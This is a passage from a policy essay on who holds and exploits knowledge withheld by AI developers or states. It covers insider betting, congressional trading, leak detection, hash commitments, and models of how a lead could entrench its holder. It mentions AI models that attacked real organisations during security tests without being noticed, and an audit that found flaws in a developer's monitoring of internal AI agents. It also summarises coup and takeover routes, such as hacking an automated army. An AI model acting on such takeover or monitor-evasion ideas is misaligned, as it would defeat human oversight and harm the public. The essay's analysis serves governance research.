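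The reply works wherever the useful part of an answer can be shared without the dangerous part. Patients can take a drug without knowing the recipe, and a bank can replace a cipher without knowing how to break it. The cheap manufacturing process is different, because every factory that used it would have to know it. Here the ban does waste something valuable, and a public authority would have to choose between that waste and the danger of sharing the process.

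Exempting a holder from the rule also creates problems. Under English law a trustee may keep a profit if the people she serves give fully informed consent, but the public cannot be fully informed about a secret. Officials would have to read the answer and consent on the public's behalf, which would make them holders too. A chemist who heard about the drug's new use might work out the reason for it. Approval also takes time. The wartime officials who could lift patent secrecy orders took months to agree, and patients would keep dying while a similar committee deliberated.

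A rule that made holders surrender their profits would waste less than a ban on use. If Boardman had been under a total ban, he would have done nothing, and the trust would have kept its poor shares. Under the rule that applied to him, the company recovered, and the family could still claim the profit. A withholding body could let holders develop a cure, pay them for their work as the English courts do, and give the rest of the profit to the public. This would suit a drug or a manufacturing process that is safe to use, but not an attack on a cipher.

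### Which rules can bind a sponsor

Most of the legal models bind individuals rather than the institutions they work for. The patent statute applies to the patent office's staff but does not stop the American government from owning patents. Texas Gulf Sulphur's employees had to refrain from trading in its shares, but the company itself spent months buying land from owners who did not know about the ore beneath it. The Second Circuit called this a legitimate corporate objective. According to the SEC Historical Society, the court found that the company had no duty to reveal the ore until it had acquired the mineral rights.

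A sponsor that owned the battery discovery could probably trade on it as well. It would owe no duty to the mine's shareholders under the reasoning in *Chiarella*. Liability under *O'Hagan* depends on deceiving the source of the information, and the sponsor would itself be the source. Even the special ban on trading before a takeover bid exempts the bidder.

To bind a sponsor, lawmakers or founders would have to give it a duty to outsiders. The easiest duty to impose is surrender of profit, because a company can be a trustee. The charter of a withholding body could require the sponsor to hold any profit from withheld answers in trust for the public. A company can also accept a non-use or defence-only rule by contract. A state can adopt either rule by law or treaty, but it can later repeal the law, and its intelligence agencies may decide for themselves what counts as defence.

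Separation can restrain a sponsor by keeping it from learning the answer. This is difficult inside a single company, because the chief executive supervises both the people who know the answer and the people who are not supposed to, and can question either group. The reviewing body would have to be outside the sponsor, and the sponsor could have no right to read the archive or power to dismiss the reviewers. The sponsor would also have to give up access to the oracle, since otherwise it could ask the same question again.

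## Whether a ban on use can be enforced

A sponsor that still has the oracle can break a rule against use by asking one question, and outsiders may never find out. Some holders will obey anyway because they agree with the rule. A holder who cares only about her own interests will compare what she could gain with the punishment she risks, as the economist Gary Becker argued about crime in general in 1968. Let $G$ be her gain, $p$ the chance that she is caught and punished, and $F$ the penalty. She abstains only if

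$$G < pF.$$

Suppose using a withheld answer would earn someone $50 million, with a 5% chance of getting caught. To deter them, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $1 billion ($50 million divided by 0.05). Hardly anyone could pay such a fine. Prison adds to the penalty, but only up to a limit. If the harshest penalty a court can impose is as bad for them as losing $100 million, the chance of catching them must be above 50% to deter them.

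To punish someone for using withheld knowledge, investigators have to notice the use, trace it to that person and prove it in court. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 20% and 50%, the overall chance is 5%.

### Holders who control the enforcer

Some uses of a secret could put the holder in charge of the people who are supposed to punish her. If $c$ is the chance of this, she faces the penalty only when it doesn't happen, and the condition becomes

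$$G < p(1-c)F.$$

If she has a 90% chance of taking control, the penalty must exceed $10 billion to deter her from seeking the same $50 million gain. If she is certain to take control, no penalty is large enough to deter her. Her gain would also be far more than $50 million, since it would include running the country. Few withheld answers would give someone a comparable chance of taking control.

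No outside authority enforces a ban on use against a state, though other states can retaliate or impose sanctions if they find out, and independent courts can sometimes restrain a government. But the government usually controls the secret files that would serve as evidence. It also has much more reason to punish an official who uses a secret for herself than one who uses it on the state's behalf.

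### Betting on secret operations

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In April prosecutors charged a special forces soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with betting on the raid, which they say he helped plan. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and bet about $33,000, mostly on American forces entering Venezuela and Maduro losing power by the end of January. He allegedly made $409,881. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* (2026), a parallel civil complaint alleges that he placed most of the bets on the night of 2 January, hours before the attack. He has pleaded not guilty.

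The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. If a soldier thought he had a 5% chance of getting caught, a 20-year sentence would work out to an expected one year in prison, in return for about $410,000. Some people would accept this, especially as judges often give less than the maximum.

In his non-disclosure agreements, Van Dyke promised never to "divulge, publish, or reveal" secret information. His lawyers plan to argue that the bets disclosed nothing classified, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). On 26 October the judge refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that secret military information can be property under fraud law, and that commodities law covers people who trade on information they have misappropriated. She left open whether Polymarket's contracts fall under that law, as The Legal 500's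 *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains. The trial was due to start on 7 December. Whatever the outcome, a withholding body could avoid part of this dispute by making its members promise not to use the withheld knowledge, as well as not to reveal it.

The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that prosecutors expect Van Dyke to argue that such betting was "common" among military personnel. A defendant has an obvious reason to claim this, but OBOZ.UA's *Ставка на войну с Ираном сделала военного в США миллионером*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes an investigation of another American service member over profits of more than $1 million on bets about Iran and Venezuela.

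Israel has similar cases. Two days before it attacked Iran in June 2025, an air force reserve major who had signed a confidentiality agreement allegedly sent a friend the date of the attack, which he had learned at a classified briefing. The friend told five other people, won $162,663 on Polymarket and split the money with him, according to the indictment described in Ynet's *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack*. Ynet's *IDF reservist, civilian charged with using state secrets to bet* reports, citing an Israeli broadcaster, that military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, discussed suspicious bets but at first decided against a formal investigation. In August 2026 the authorities arrested another air force officer. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports that an officer in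 an earlier case had claimed the whole air force was gambling.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of holders break the rules, because nobody knows how many bets went unnoticed. But if the accusations are true, signed promises and the threat of prison don't stop everyone. These bets were also unusually easy to detect, because Polymarket's bets are public. Journalists noticed the Maduro bets within days, and Polymarket says it alerted the Justice Department itself. An agency that reads foreign messages by breaking a cipher leaves no such public record.

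Governments also had a selfish reason to act. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that foreign intelligence services could follow soldiers' bets to predict American operations (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*). The soldier's alleged bets risked exposing a secret that the government was keeping so that it could carry out the raid. A sponsor would probably enforce a rule against private trading for the same reason, and still use the knowledge for its own purposes.

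### Trading by members of Congress

Members of the US Congress learn about investigations, contracts and new laws before the public does, and they write the rules on how they may use this knowledge. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that insider-trading law applies to them and required them to report their trades within 45 days. Failing to report a trade over $1,000 brings a fine of $200, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*. Even if every missing report led to a fine, a member who could gain more than $200 by hiding a trade would still profit. Insider trading itself carries much heavier penalties, but prosecutors have to find the trade and prove what the member knew.

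Evidence is mixed on whether members of Congress profit from their knowledge. *Capitol Gains*, an investment newsletter (LongYield, 2026), cites academic findings that senators beat the market by 12% a year and House members by 6%. Those figures come from research led by Alan Ziobrowski on trades between 1985 and 2001. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller later found that members' portfolios trailed the market between 2004 and 2008. The advantage, if it was ever real, may therefore have disappeared before the STOCK Act.

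Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, collected the trades that all members and their immediate families made after the Act, from 2012 to 2023. On average, their portfolios did no better than the market, whereas people trading on valuable secrets would presumably have beaten it. Members tended to hold what financial professionals recommended, and the timing of their trades followed the mood of small investors on social media.

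The average could hide a few people who know much more than the rest. *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) compares each member of Congress who became a leader, such as a Speaker or party whip, with an ordinary member of similar age, tenure, party, chamber and gender. Both groups invested poorly before the promotions, but afterwards the leaders outperformed their matched colleagues by 47 percentage points a year.

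That enormous gap rests on only 20 people who traded both before and after becoming leaders, so a few very successful investors could account for much of it. But the pattern of the trades also suggests inside knowledge. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (Wei and Zhou, 2025), a summary of the research, reports that companies were more likely to face investigations or hearings in the months after a leader sold their shares. Leaders' trades also predicted news that company executives would have known in advance, such as dividend increases, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits. Leaders earned especially high returns on companies that had donated to their campaigns or had headquarters in their home states.

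These results can be consistent with Chen and Sacerdote's. If 10 of 500 members earned 47 points more than the others on equal investments, the average return would rise by less than one point. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a paper from Boston College, also finds that some members consistently trade more profitably than their peers, and attributes this partly to weak disclosure rules and lax enforcement.

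Members of a withholding body would be more like congressional leaders than like average members of Congress, because they would be few, well informed and able to influence events. Part of the leaders' trading profit may come from this influence. Wei and Zhou found that companies whose shares leaders bought later won more government contracts, and that the leaders' parties became more likely to support bills that helped those companies. A ban on using secret information would not stop a leader from steering contracts to a company whose shares she owns.

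### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft warns selected security companies about flaws in its products before the public learns of them, so that the companies can prepare defences. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations around the world, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then examined whether the warnings had leaked to Chinese hackers, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025).

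The timing of the attacks looked suspicious. Microsoft had sent notices to its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Investigates Possible MAPP Leak After SharePoint Hacks*. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's own analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, a day before the first patch. The hackers' method also got around that patch. Breached.company quotes Dustin Childs, a security researcher, as concluding that "a leak happened here somewhere".

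That was an inference from the timing. Nobody has published evidence that a particular partner passed on details of the flaws. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so other people knew about the problem. The hackers may also have found the flaws themselves.

Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme in August. It reportedly stopped giving working exploit code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government, and now gives them only general written descriptions (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). In 2012, it had expelled a Chinese security company for leaking, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*.

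When many organisations have the same secret, investigators may find clear signs that somebody misused it and still not know whom to punish, so each organisation's chance of getting caught is low. Microsoft could reduce what it shared without identifying a culprit, but this also left honest Chinese companies with less information for protecting their customers.

### Logs, trading limits and outside auditors

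An access log makes a culprit easier to identify by recording who opened which answer, and who questioned the oracle and when. If 200 people could have read the battery discovery but only four opened the file, investigators have four people to question first. The log doesn't record what those four told others. Somebody outside the sponsor also needs a copy, because the sponsor's own staff could alter the log.

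A log is of little use if nobody reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The company said the earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In September Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company that it had not released the logs he had requested, and that outsiders therefore could not test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep parts of the logs private, and it had agreed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Members of Congress would have the same difficulty checking whether employees had misused an answer, although these incidents concerned the conduct of models.

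Limits on trading are easier to check because brokers keep records. An institution can require its members to put their savings in broad funds or to get permission before each trade. Wei and Zhou suggest either banning members of Congress from owning individual shares or appointing independent monitors to supervise leaders' trades. Such limits are harder to enforce on prediction markets, where people can bet under pseudonyms, pay in cryptocurrency or, as in the Israeli case, have a friend place the bet.

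Outside auditors can look for weaknesses that the sponsor has missed or prefers not to mention. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor of a withholding body could often work from the logs and trading records without reading the answers. But she would have to learn a withheld process to judge whether a new product uses it, and that would make her a holder too.

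### What developers must say about internal use

Outsiders also need to know what a developer does with a model in the months before its release. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 now requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used their models. Neither specifies in detail what developers must disclose about internal use.

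Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior those employees are, which uses are prohibited, what kinds of task the model does, whether its interactions are logged, and how the arrangement is audited. Developers would also report what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal ones. Developers may object that such details would help competitors or attackers, so the paper suggests publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

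This would help outsiders see who has privileged access, but it was designed mainly for a different problem. The paper defines internally deployed models by their work on AI research, training data, safety tests and the developer's own computing systems, so a model that a company used only to pick investments or study a rival's products might fall outside the definition. The company would also be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need some way to check the report against the logs.

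### Proving possession without revealing the secret

A holder can prove later that she had a secret on a certain date without revealing it at the time. She uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which works as a fingerprint. The method is known as a hash commitment:

1. She writes the secret in a file and adds a long random number.
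2. She runs the file through the hash function.
3. She publishes the fingerprint and the name of the function, but keeps the file.
4. When the danger has passed, she publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

If she changes even one letter of the file, the fingerprint will almost certainly be completely different. Anthropic used SHA3-224, a function that produces a 224-bit fingerprint, usually written as 56 characters. To cheat, she would need to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint, which would take about $2^{112}$ attempts, or more than 100 trillion years at a trillion attempts a second.

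The random number makes short secrets harder to guess. If the file contained only the name of a flawed product, an attacker could run the names of 1,000 popular products through the function and see which one matched. If the file also contained a long random number, the attacker would have to guess the number too.

Anthropic published 14 of these fingerprints, for reports on unrepaired flaws, when it announced Mythos in April 2026, according to *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* by Sonatype, a company that sells security software. Based on Anthropic's disclosure deadlines, Sonatype expected the files to appear between July and early September. Once Anthropic releases a file, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had the report by April. Until then, the fingerprint does not show that the flaw is real, or even that the file describes one.

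A matching file shows that the holder had the secret by a certain date, but she may have had it for years before. It doesn't show who else had a copy or whether anyone used it. Anthropic could have published the same 14 fingerprints even if an employee had sold all the flaws to a foreign government the day before. No fingerprint can rule out such use, because using a secret doesn't change the file.

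A holder could also publish fingerprints for the harmless answers and none for the one she intends to exploit. A withholding body could prevent this by having the oracle automatically publish a numbered fingerprint of every answer as soon as it produces one. An auditor could then ask for any missing file. If the file contained a pathogen recipe, the auditor would have to examine it in private, and the body would have to keep it, so it could not destroy the recipe after review.

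Automatic fingerprints would make some misuse easier to prove. If the sponsor began selling its shares in the mine an hour after the oracle produced the battery discovery, the timing would be strong evidence against it. The fingerprints would reveal much less about an intelligence agency with a new way to break a cipher, because outsiders have no record of when the agency began reading other people's messages.

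## How secret knowledge could entrench a developer or a state

When outsiders cannot tell whether a developer or state is using the knowledge it withholds, the main limit on its power is time, because most secrets get out eventually and the advantage then ends. But while the advantage lasts, the developer or state may be able to use it to gain something that outlasts the secret, such as control of an army or of the factories that make AI chips. Entrenchment means turning a temporary advantage into a position that rivals and voters can no longer reverse.

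### Ordinary leads and decisive ones

The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first developer of superintelligent AI to gain one. These experts think that AI will take over the work of improving AI, and that the leader will then pull further ahead and invent weapons its opponents cannot resist. In their view, the leader could disable its opponents' defences using few resources and shut down their AI projects by force or by threat. Other experts the paper describes expect AI to do much of people's work without overturning the balance of power between states.

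An ordinary lead gives a developer or a state much less power than entrenchment would. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet Stalin kept control of eastern Europe. A company whose model is four months ahead can win customers, but its rivals keep training models and courts can still give it orders.

A developer or a state can entrench itself without dominating the world. A president who uses secret knowledge to make elections unwinnable for the opposition has entrenched himself at home, even if several other countries have stronger armies. A company can entrench itself in a market and still fear that the government will break it up.

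### From an edge to entrenchment

Suppose an unreleased model discovers a much cheaper way to train AI, and the developer keeps it secret because terrorists could use it to build a dangerous model. The developer could then entrench itself in four steps:

1. It trains its next model with the method, and the better model finds further improvements sooner.
2. Rivals fall behind because they have to discover the method for themselves.
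3. The developer turns its lead into money, and the money into computers and political influence. A state could turn the same lead into military force.
4. It uses these to stop rivals from catching up or voters from interfering.

By the end the method could leak without helping rivals much, because they would lack the computers to use it.

Most withheld answers would not entrench their holder. The battery discovery makes money once and brings no further advantage. A cipher break could do more, because its holder could read rivals' research as they write it. A method for improving AI is the most likely to entrench its holder, since each improvement helps to find the next.

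### How large a lead can grow

How far the leader gets ahead depends on how fast it does research and how fast others learn from it. Let $G$ be the lead, measured as the number of months its rivals would need to reach the point where the leader is now. Let $s$ be the leader's research speed compared with theirs. If $s$ is 1.5, the leader does a month and a half of their work every month, so its lead grows by half a month. Meanwhile rivals learn from leaks, published papers and staff they hire away, which removes a share $c$ of the lead each month. The monthly change in the lead is

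$$(s-1)-cG.$$

The lead stops growing when research adds as much as imitation removes, at

$$G=\frac{s-1}{c}.$$

With $s$ at 1.5 and $c$ at 0.1, the lead settles at 5 months. If secrecy halves $c$ to 0.05, the lead settles at 10 months. These values of $s$ and $c$ are illustrative, because nobody has measured either one. A leader that starts level with its rivals would take about 7 months to build half of the 5-month lead, and about 14 months to build half of the 10-month lead.

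If $s$ stays the same, the lead settles unless secrecy is perfect ($c = 0$), in which case it grows by half a month every month indefinitely. But $s$ may rise as the lead grows, because a developer with better AI can do faster research. Suppose each month of lead adds $b$ to $s$. If $b$ is smaller than $c$, the lead settles at $(s_0-1)/(c-b)$, where $s_0$ is the leader's relative speed before it has any lead. If $b$ is at least as large as $c$, the lead never settles.

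| Extra speed from each month of lead ($b$) | Share of the lead lost each month ($c$) | Where the lead settles if $s_0$ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5 months |
| None | 0.05 | 10 months |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 months |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | It keeps growing |

Secrecy is therefore more dangerous when research results speed up further research, because halving $c$ can then make the lead grow without limit rather than just double.

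Secrecy may also encourage theft. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on relations with China, pointed out that outsiders could not test Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that backlogs of thousands of new software flaws made AI companies more tempting targets. A successful theft could end a lead in a day, so assuming that a lead shrinks steadily each month does not capture this risk well.

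### Exclusive access between projects and within them

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that access to the most capable AI could become concentrated, because fewer projects may be able to build it and fewer people inside each project may be able to use it.

They expect the number of leading projects to fall partly because of cost, and cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research might also pull ahead of the others. A government might instead merge the projects to keep the technology from terrorists and foreign states, and they think a merger could create a lead of many years. In the lead model, it would raise $s$ by pooling computers and lower $c$ by tightening security. A project that was already ahead could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying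 for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging their work.

Many employees of an AI project can use its newest model today, often with few safety limits. Davidson and his co-authors expect developers to restrict access as models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption, arguing that the limits slow her down, and a head of state could cite national security. If AI replaced the human researchers, they would no longer need access, and a few executives might control millions of AI researchers whose abilities nobody else knew about. Restricting access for safety would then also leave fewer people able to notice and report misuse.

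Such a group could try to take over a country in several ways. It could hack an automated army, disabling some of its robots and commanding the rest. It could have AI systems design and build weapons in secret, with no human workers to raise the alarm. A head of state could use exclusive AI advice to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and prosecute opponents selectively. Controlling part of an army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene. Legal penalties would not deter plotters who expected to control the courts afterwards.

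All this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report. Hacking an automated army also requires a country that has replaced many of its soldiers with machines. But the necessary abilities may not all develop at the same time. In 2026, Mythos was already very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while no AI had a comparable ability to build a secret army.

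### Turning a temporary lead into lasting dominance

A leading company or country could also entrench itself gradually and legally. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. During that decade, the leaders could acquire valuable assets before others recognised their importance. They might buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, or build solar farms in space or on the high seas, where ownership is unclear. They could also file patents on an unprecedented scale, or help write regulations that make it harder for others to catch up.

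Someone who learned from an AI's withheld answer which mineral the next generation of chips would need could buy the mines cheaply and still own them after the answer became public. Eli Whitney missed an early chance of this kind when he failed to buy cotton land before anyone else knew about his gin.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a toy model to show how a lead that stays the same in time can grow in size. Suppose an economy's size after $t$ periods is $e^{t^n}$, and the leader is one period ahead on the same path. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

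$$e^{(t+1)^n-t^n}.$$

If $n$ is 1, growth is steady and the leader is always about 2.7 times as large as its rivals. If $n$ is 2, growth keeps accelerating, and the leader is about 20 times as large after one period and about 150 times as large after two. The rivals are still one period behind, but the leader grows much more in that period.

A lead that settles at 5 months could therefore still become decisive if progress is fast enough. If a century of progress took a decade, 5 months would contain about four years of progress at the ordinary rate. The gap widens in the toy model only because growth keeps accelerating, which no real economy could sustain forever.

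Dominance could also outlast the people who established it. Dictators die, and their supporters can become less loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could instead rely on AI systems with fixed values, which it could store and copy.

Some ways of using secret knowledge to entrench power would reveal the secret. A patent application normally becomes public, and people would ask why a company was suddenly buying mines. Property rights also last only while somebody enforces them. A company that bought every important mine would depend on governments to respect its claims, whereas a state with a large military lead could enforce its own.

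### Why a lead might not last

The simplest objection is that AI knowledge spreads too quickly to entrench anyone. Competitors introduced models similar to Mythos within about four months, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about as long. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which claimed that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This looks wrong so far, but the claim was about later models, so it is too early to reject it completely.

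A short average lag can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the developers could have got those results but ordinary customers could not.

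Physical work may slow the leader too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A leader also needs chips, factories and electricity, which take time to obtain however much it spends.

In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude was helping to build its successors faster than expected and called for the option of slowing or halting development, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but it found no sustained doubling of the pace.

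These two findings fit together. If AI did a share $f$ of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

With $f$ at 26%, the factor is only about 1.35. Doubling the pace would require half the work to take no time. But at 90% the factor would be 10, so a small effect now does not rule out a very large one later. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution. Because $s$ compares the leader with its rivals, AI that speeds up every developer's research equally doesn't increase anyone's lead.

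OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 offers some reassurance about secrecy, because the company could have kept them and rivals can now build on them. The manuscripts came from an unreleased model. Many include proofs that software can check, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. But the company kept the model, which may be worth more than all 722 manuscripts because it can write others. Nobody outside the company knows how many results it held back.

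Leaders also depend on people who can refuse to help. Soldiers can disobey a coup leader, and employees can report a chief executive to the police. This protection is still strong because people lead most of the research, even at Anthropic. Forethought worries that it would weaken as AI replaced soldiers, officials and researchers. If so, it would be weakest when a developer's lead in AI was most dangerous.

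### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order that suspended two of Anthropic's newer models tested how much control a leading developer has over its own lead. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips used to train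 one.

The order appears to have originated with Amazon researchers, who told the government that they might have found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked the Commerce Department what analysis it had done. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the government had given no official explanation at that point.

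On 26 June the government let approved American institutions use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access this way, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks. Fable returned the next day with tighter safeguards.

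For about four days, approved American organisations could search for software flaws with Mythos 5 while foreign customers could not. That is too short to entrench anyone. The episode is more useful as evidence of who can decide which models are too dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that the government, not the companies, will now make that decision. This supports Christiano's view that a state is likely to take over a dominant company's advantage.

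The government also had limited power, since it faced questions from Congress and lifted the controls after 18 days. But it had acted without published criteria against a company it was already fighting over military use of AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if officials can use safety measures as political leverage over companies, people should also examine how access restrictions affect democratic accountability.

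### Government access before release

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump issued an executive order requesting early access to cyber models, which could give the government a regular head start. The order allows up to 30 days of early access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted only 14.

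Developers can decline, and Compliance Week notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. But what happened to Fable may make them reluctant to do so. Agencies will use a classified test to help choose the models, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers will have little ability to challenge the result.

If a developer finished a major model every four months and the government got each one 30 days before the other partners, the government would be ahead of them about a quarter of the time. Thirty days is longer than the researchers in the RAND study usually needed to turn a software flaw into a working exploit. Agencies could also spend the month repairing their own systems.

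OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 but said it did not think government control of access "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A month's head start over American companies would do little to protect a government from its voters. Its advantage over foreign states could be much larger, because they may wait longer for a model or never get the full version.

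### States without their own developers

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and their companies made the 50 top-ranked models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Almost all other states rely on foreign companies for the best systems, so another government can cut off their access.

A producing state can exploit this dependence by restoring access to some countries and not others, and asking for something in return, such as less cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates accepted such conditions in exchange for American technology. Sometimes the threat of restrictions is enough. According to Duncan, officials considered export controls after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company, but held off when Anthropic withdrew the company's access.

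Dependent states may also reveal secrets by asking questions. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow an argument from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the centre of a network can monitor what passes through it as well as cut others off. A foreign ministry that asks an American model to examine its software is telling an American company where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic has a good reason to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, since it uses the data to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, but a foreign government might still worry about who else could obtain the records.

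A country that loses access to the best models can still be attacked by people who use them. Criminals can run open-weight models, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers used ordinary access to an Anthropic tool to target about 30 organisations in 2025. A dependent state could face attacks that use nearly the best AI without having the best AI to defend itself.

Dependent states can respond by building their own systems. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives. Something similar may happen with AI. The French president has warned that European governments cannot build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

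Catching up in AI is harder because the leading models keep improving. The cost of training one has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore afford to match last year's leading model but not this year's. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states would do better to run open-weight models on their own computers, which costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions. This would protect routine services from a foreign government's orders, but it would not give a state access to what a producing country withholds.

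American developers also need foreign customers, which gives their government a reason not to cut off access too often. The Stimson Center points out that countries fearing another ban may turn to Chinese models. The June order suggests that officials will sometimes accept that risk.

### When a developer judges its own discoveries

A developer that decides whether its own discovery is too dangerous to publish has a conflict of interest. Let $B$ be the benefit to the public if it publishes, $H$ the expected harm, and $L$ what the developer itself would lose to competitors. The public is better off with publication if $B>H$. A developer that cares about the public and its own business equally will publish only if

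$$B>H+L.$$

Suppose a new training method has a benefit of 60 and a harm of 40, and the developer would lose 30 by publishing it. The developer withholds it, although the public would gain from its release. Because the danger is real, the managers may sincerely believe it was their reason for withholding the method.

With a finished product, the developer instead has an incentive to release, because it earns money from sales. If the benefit is 60, the harm is 70 and the developer would gain 30 from sales, $L$ is −30 and the developer releases something it should have withheld. A developer's claim that something is dangerous is therefore most believable when withholding it loses the developer money. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos from the public, though it also gained influence in Washington. A company gives up much less when it calls its best research method dangerous and keeps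 it secret.

Developers can also ask governments to restrict other companies' models. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies published a statement defending open models, arguing that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. In the same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. Their concern is reasonable, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But limits would also remove cheap competitors to their products. The companies defending open models have commercial interests too, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run them and Meta releases its own.

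The Fable order involved a similar mixture of interests. Amazon, whose warning apparently led to the order, is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Nobody has shown that these interests affected the warning. A company with no stake in the market would have been easier to trust, but it might not have had researchers able to find the problem.

Giving the decision to the government creates a different conflict of interest. Each time the NSA's director decides that the June executive order covers a model, the agency may get to use that model before others have it.

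## Ways to spread or remove the advantage

A ban on using withheld answers leaves them with the company or government that has them, and relies on catching violators. The alternatives change who has the knowledge or who keeps the money it earns. Most of them undercut a premise of the argument that withholding knowledge gives power.

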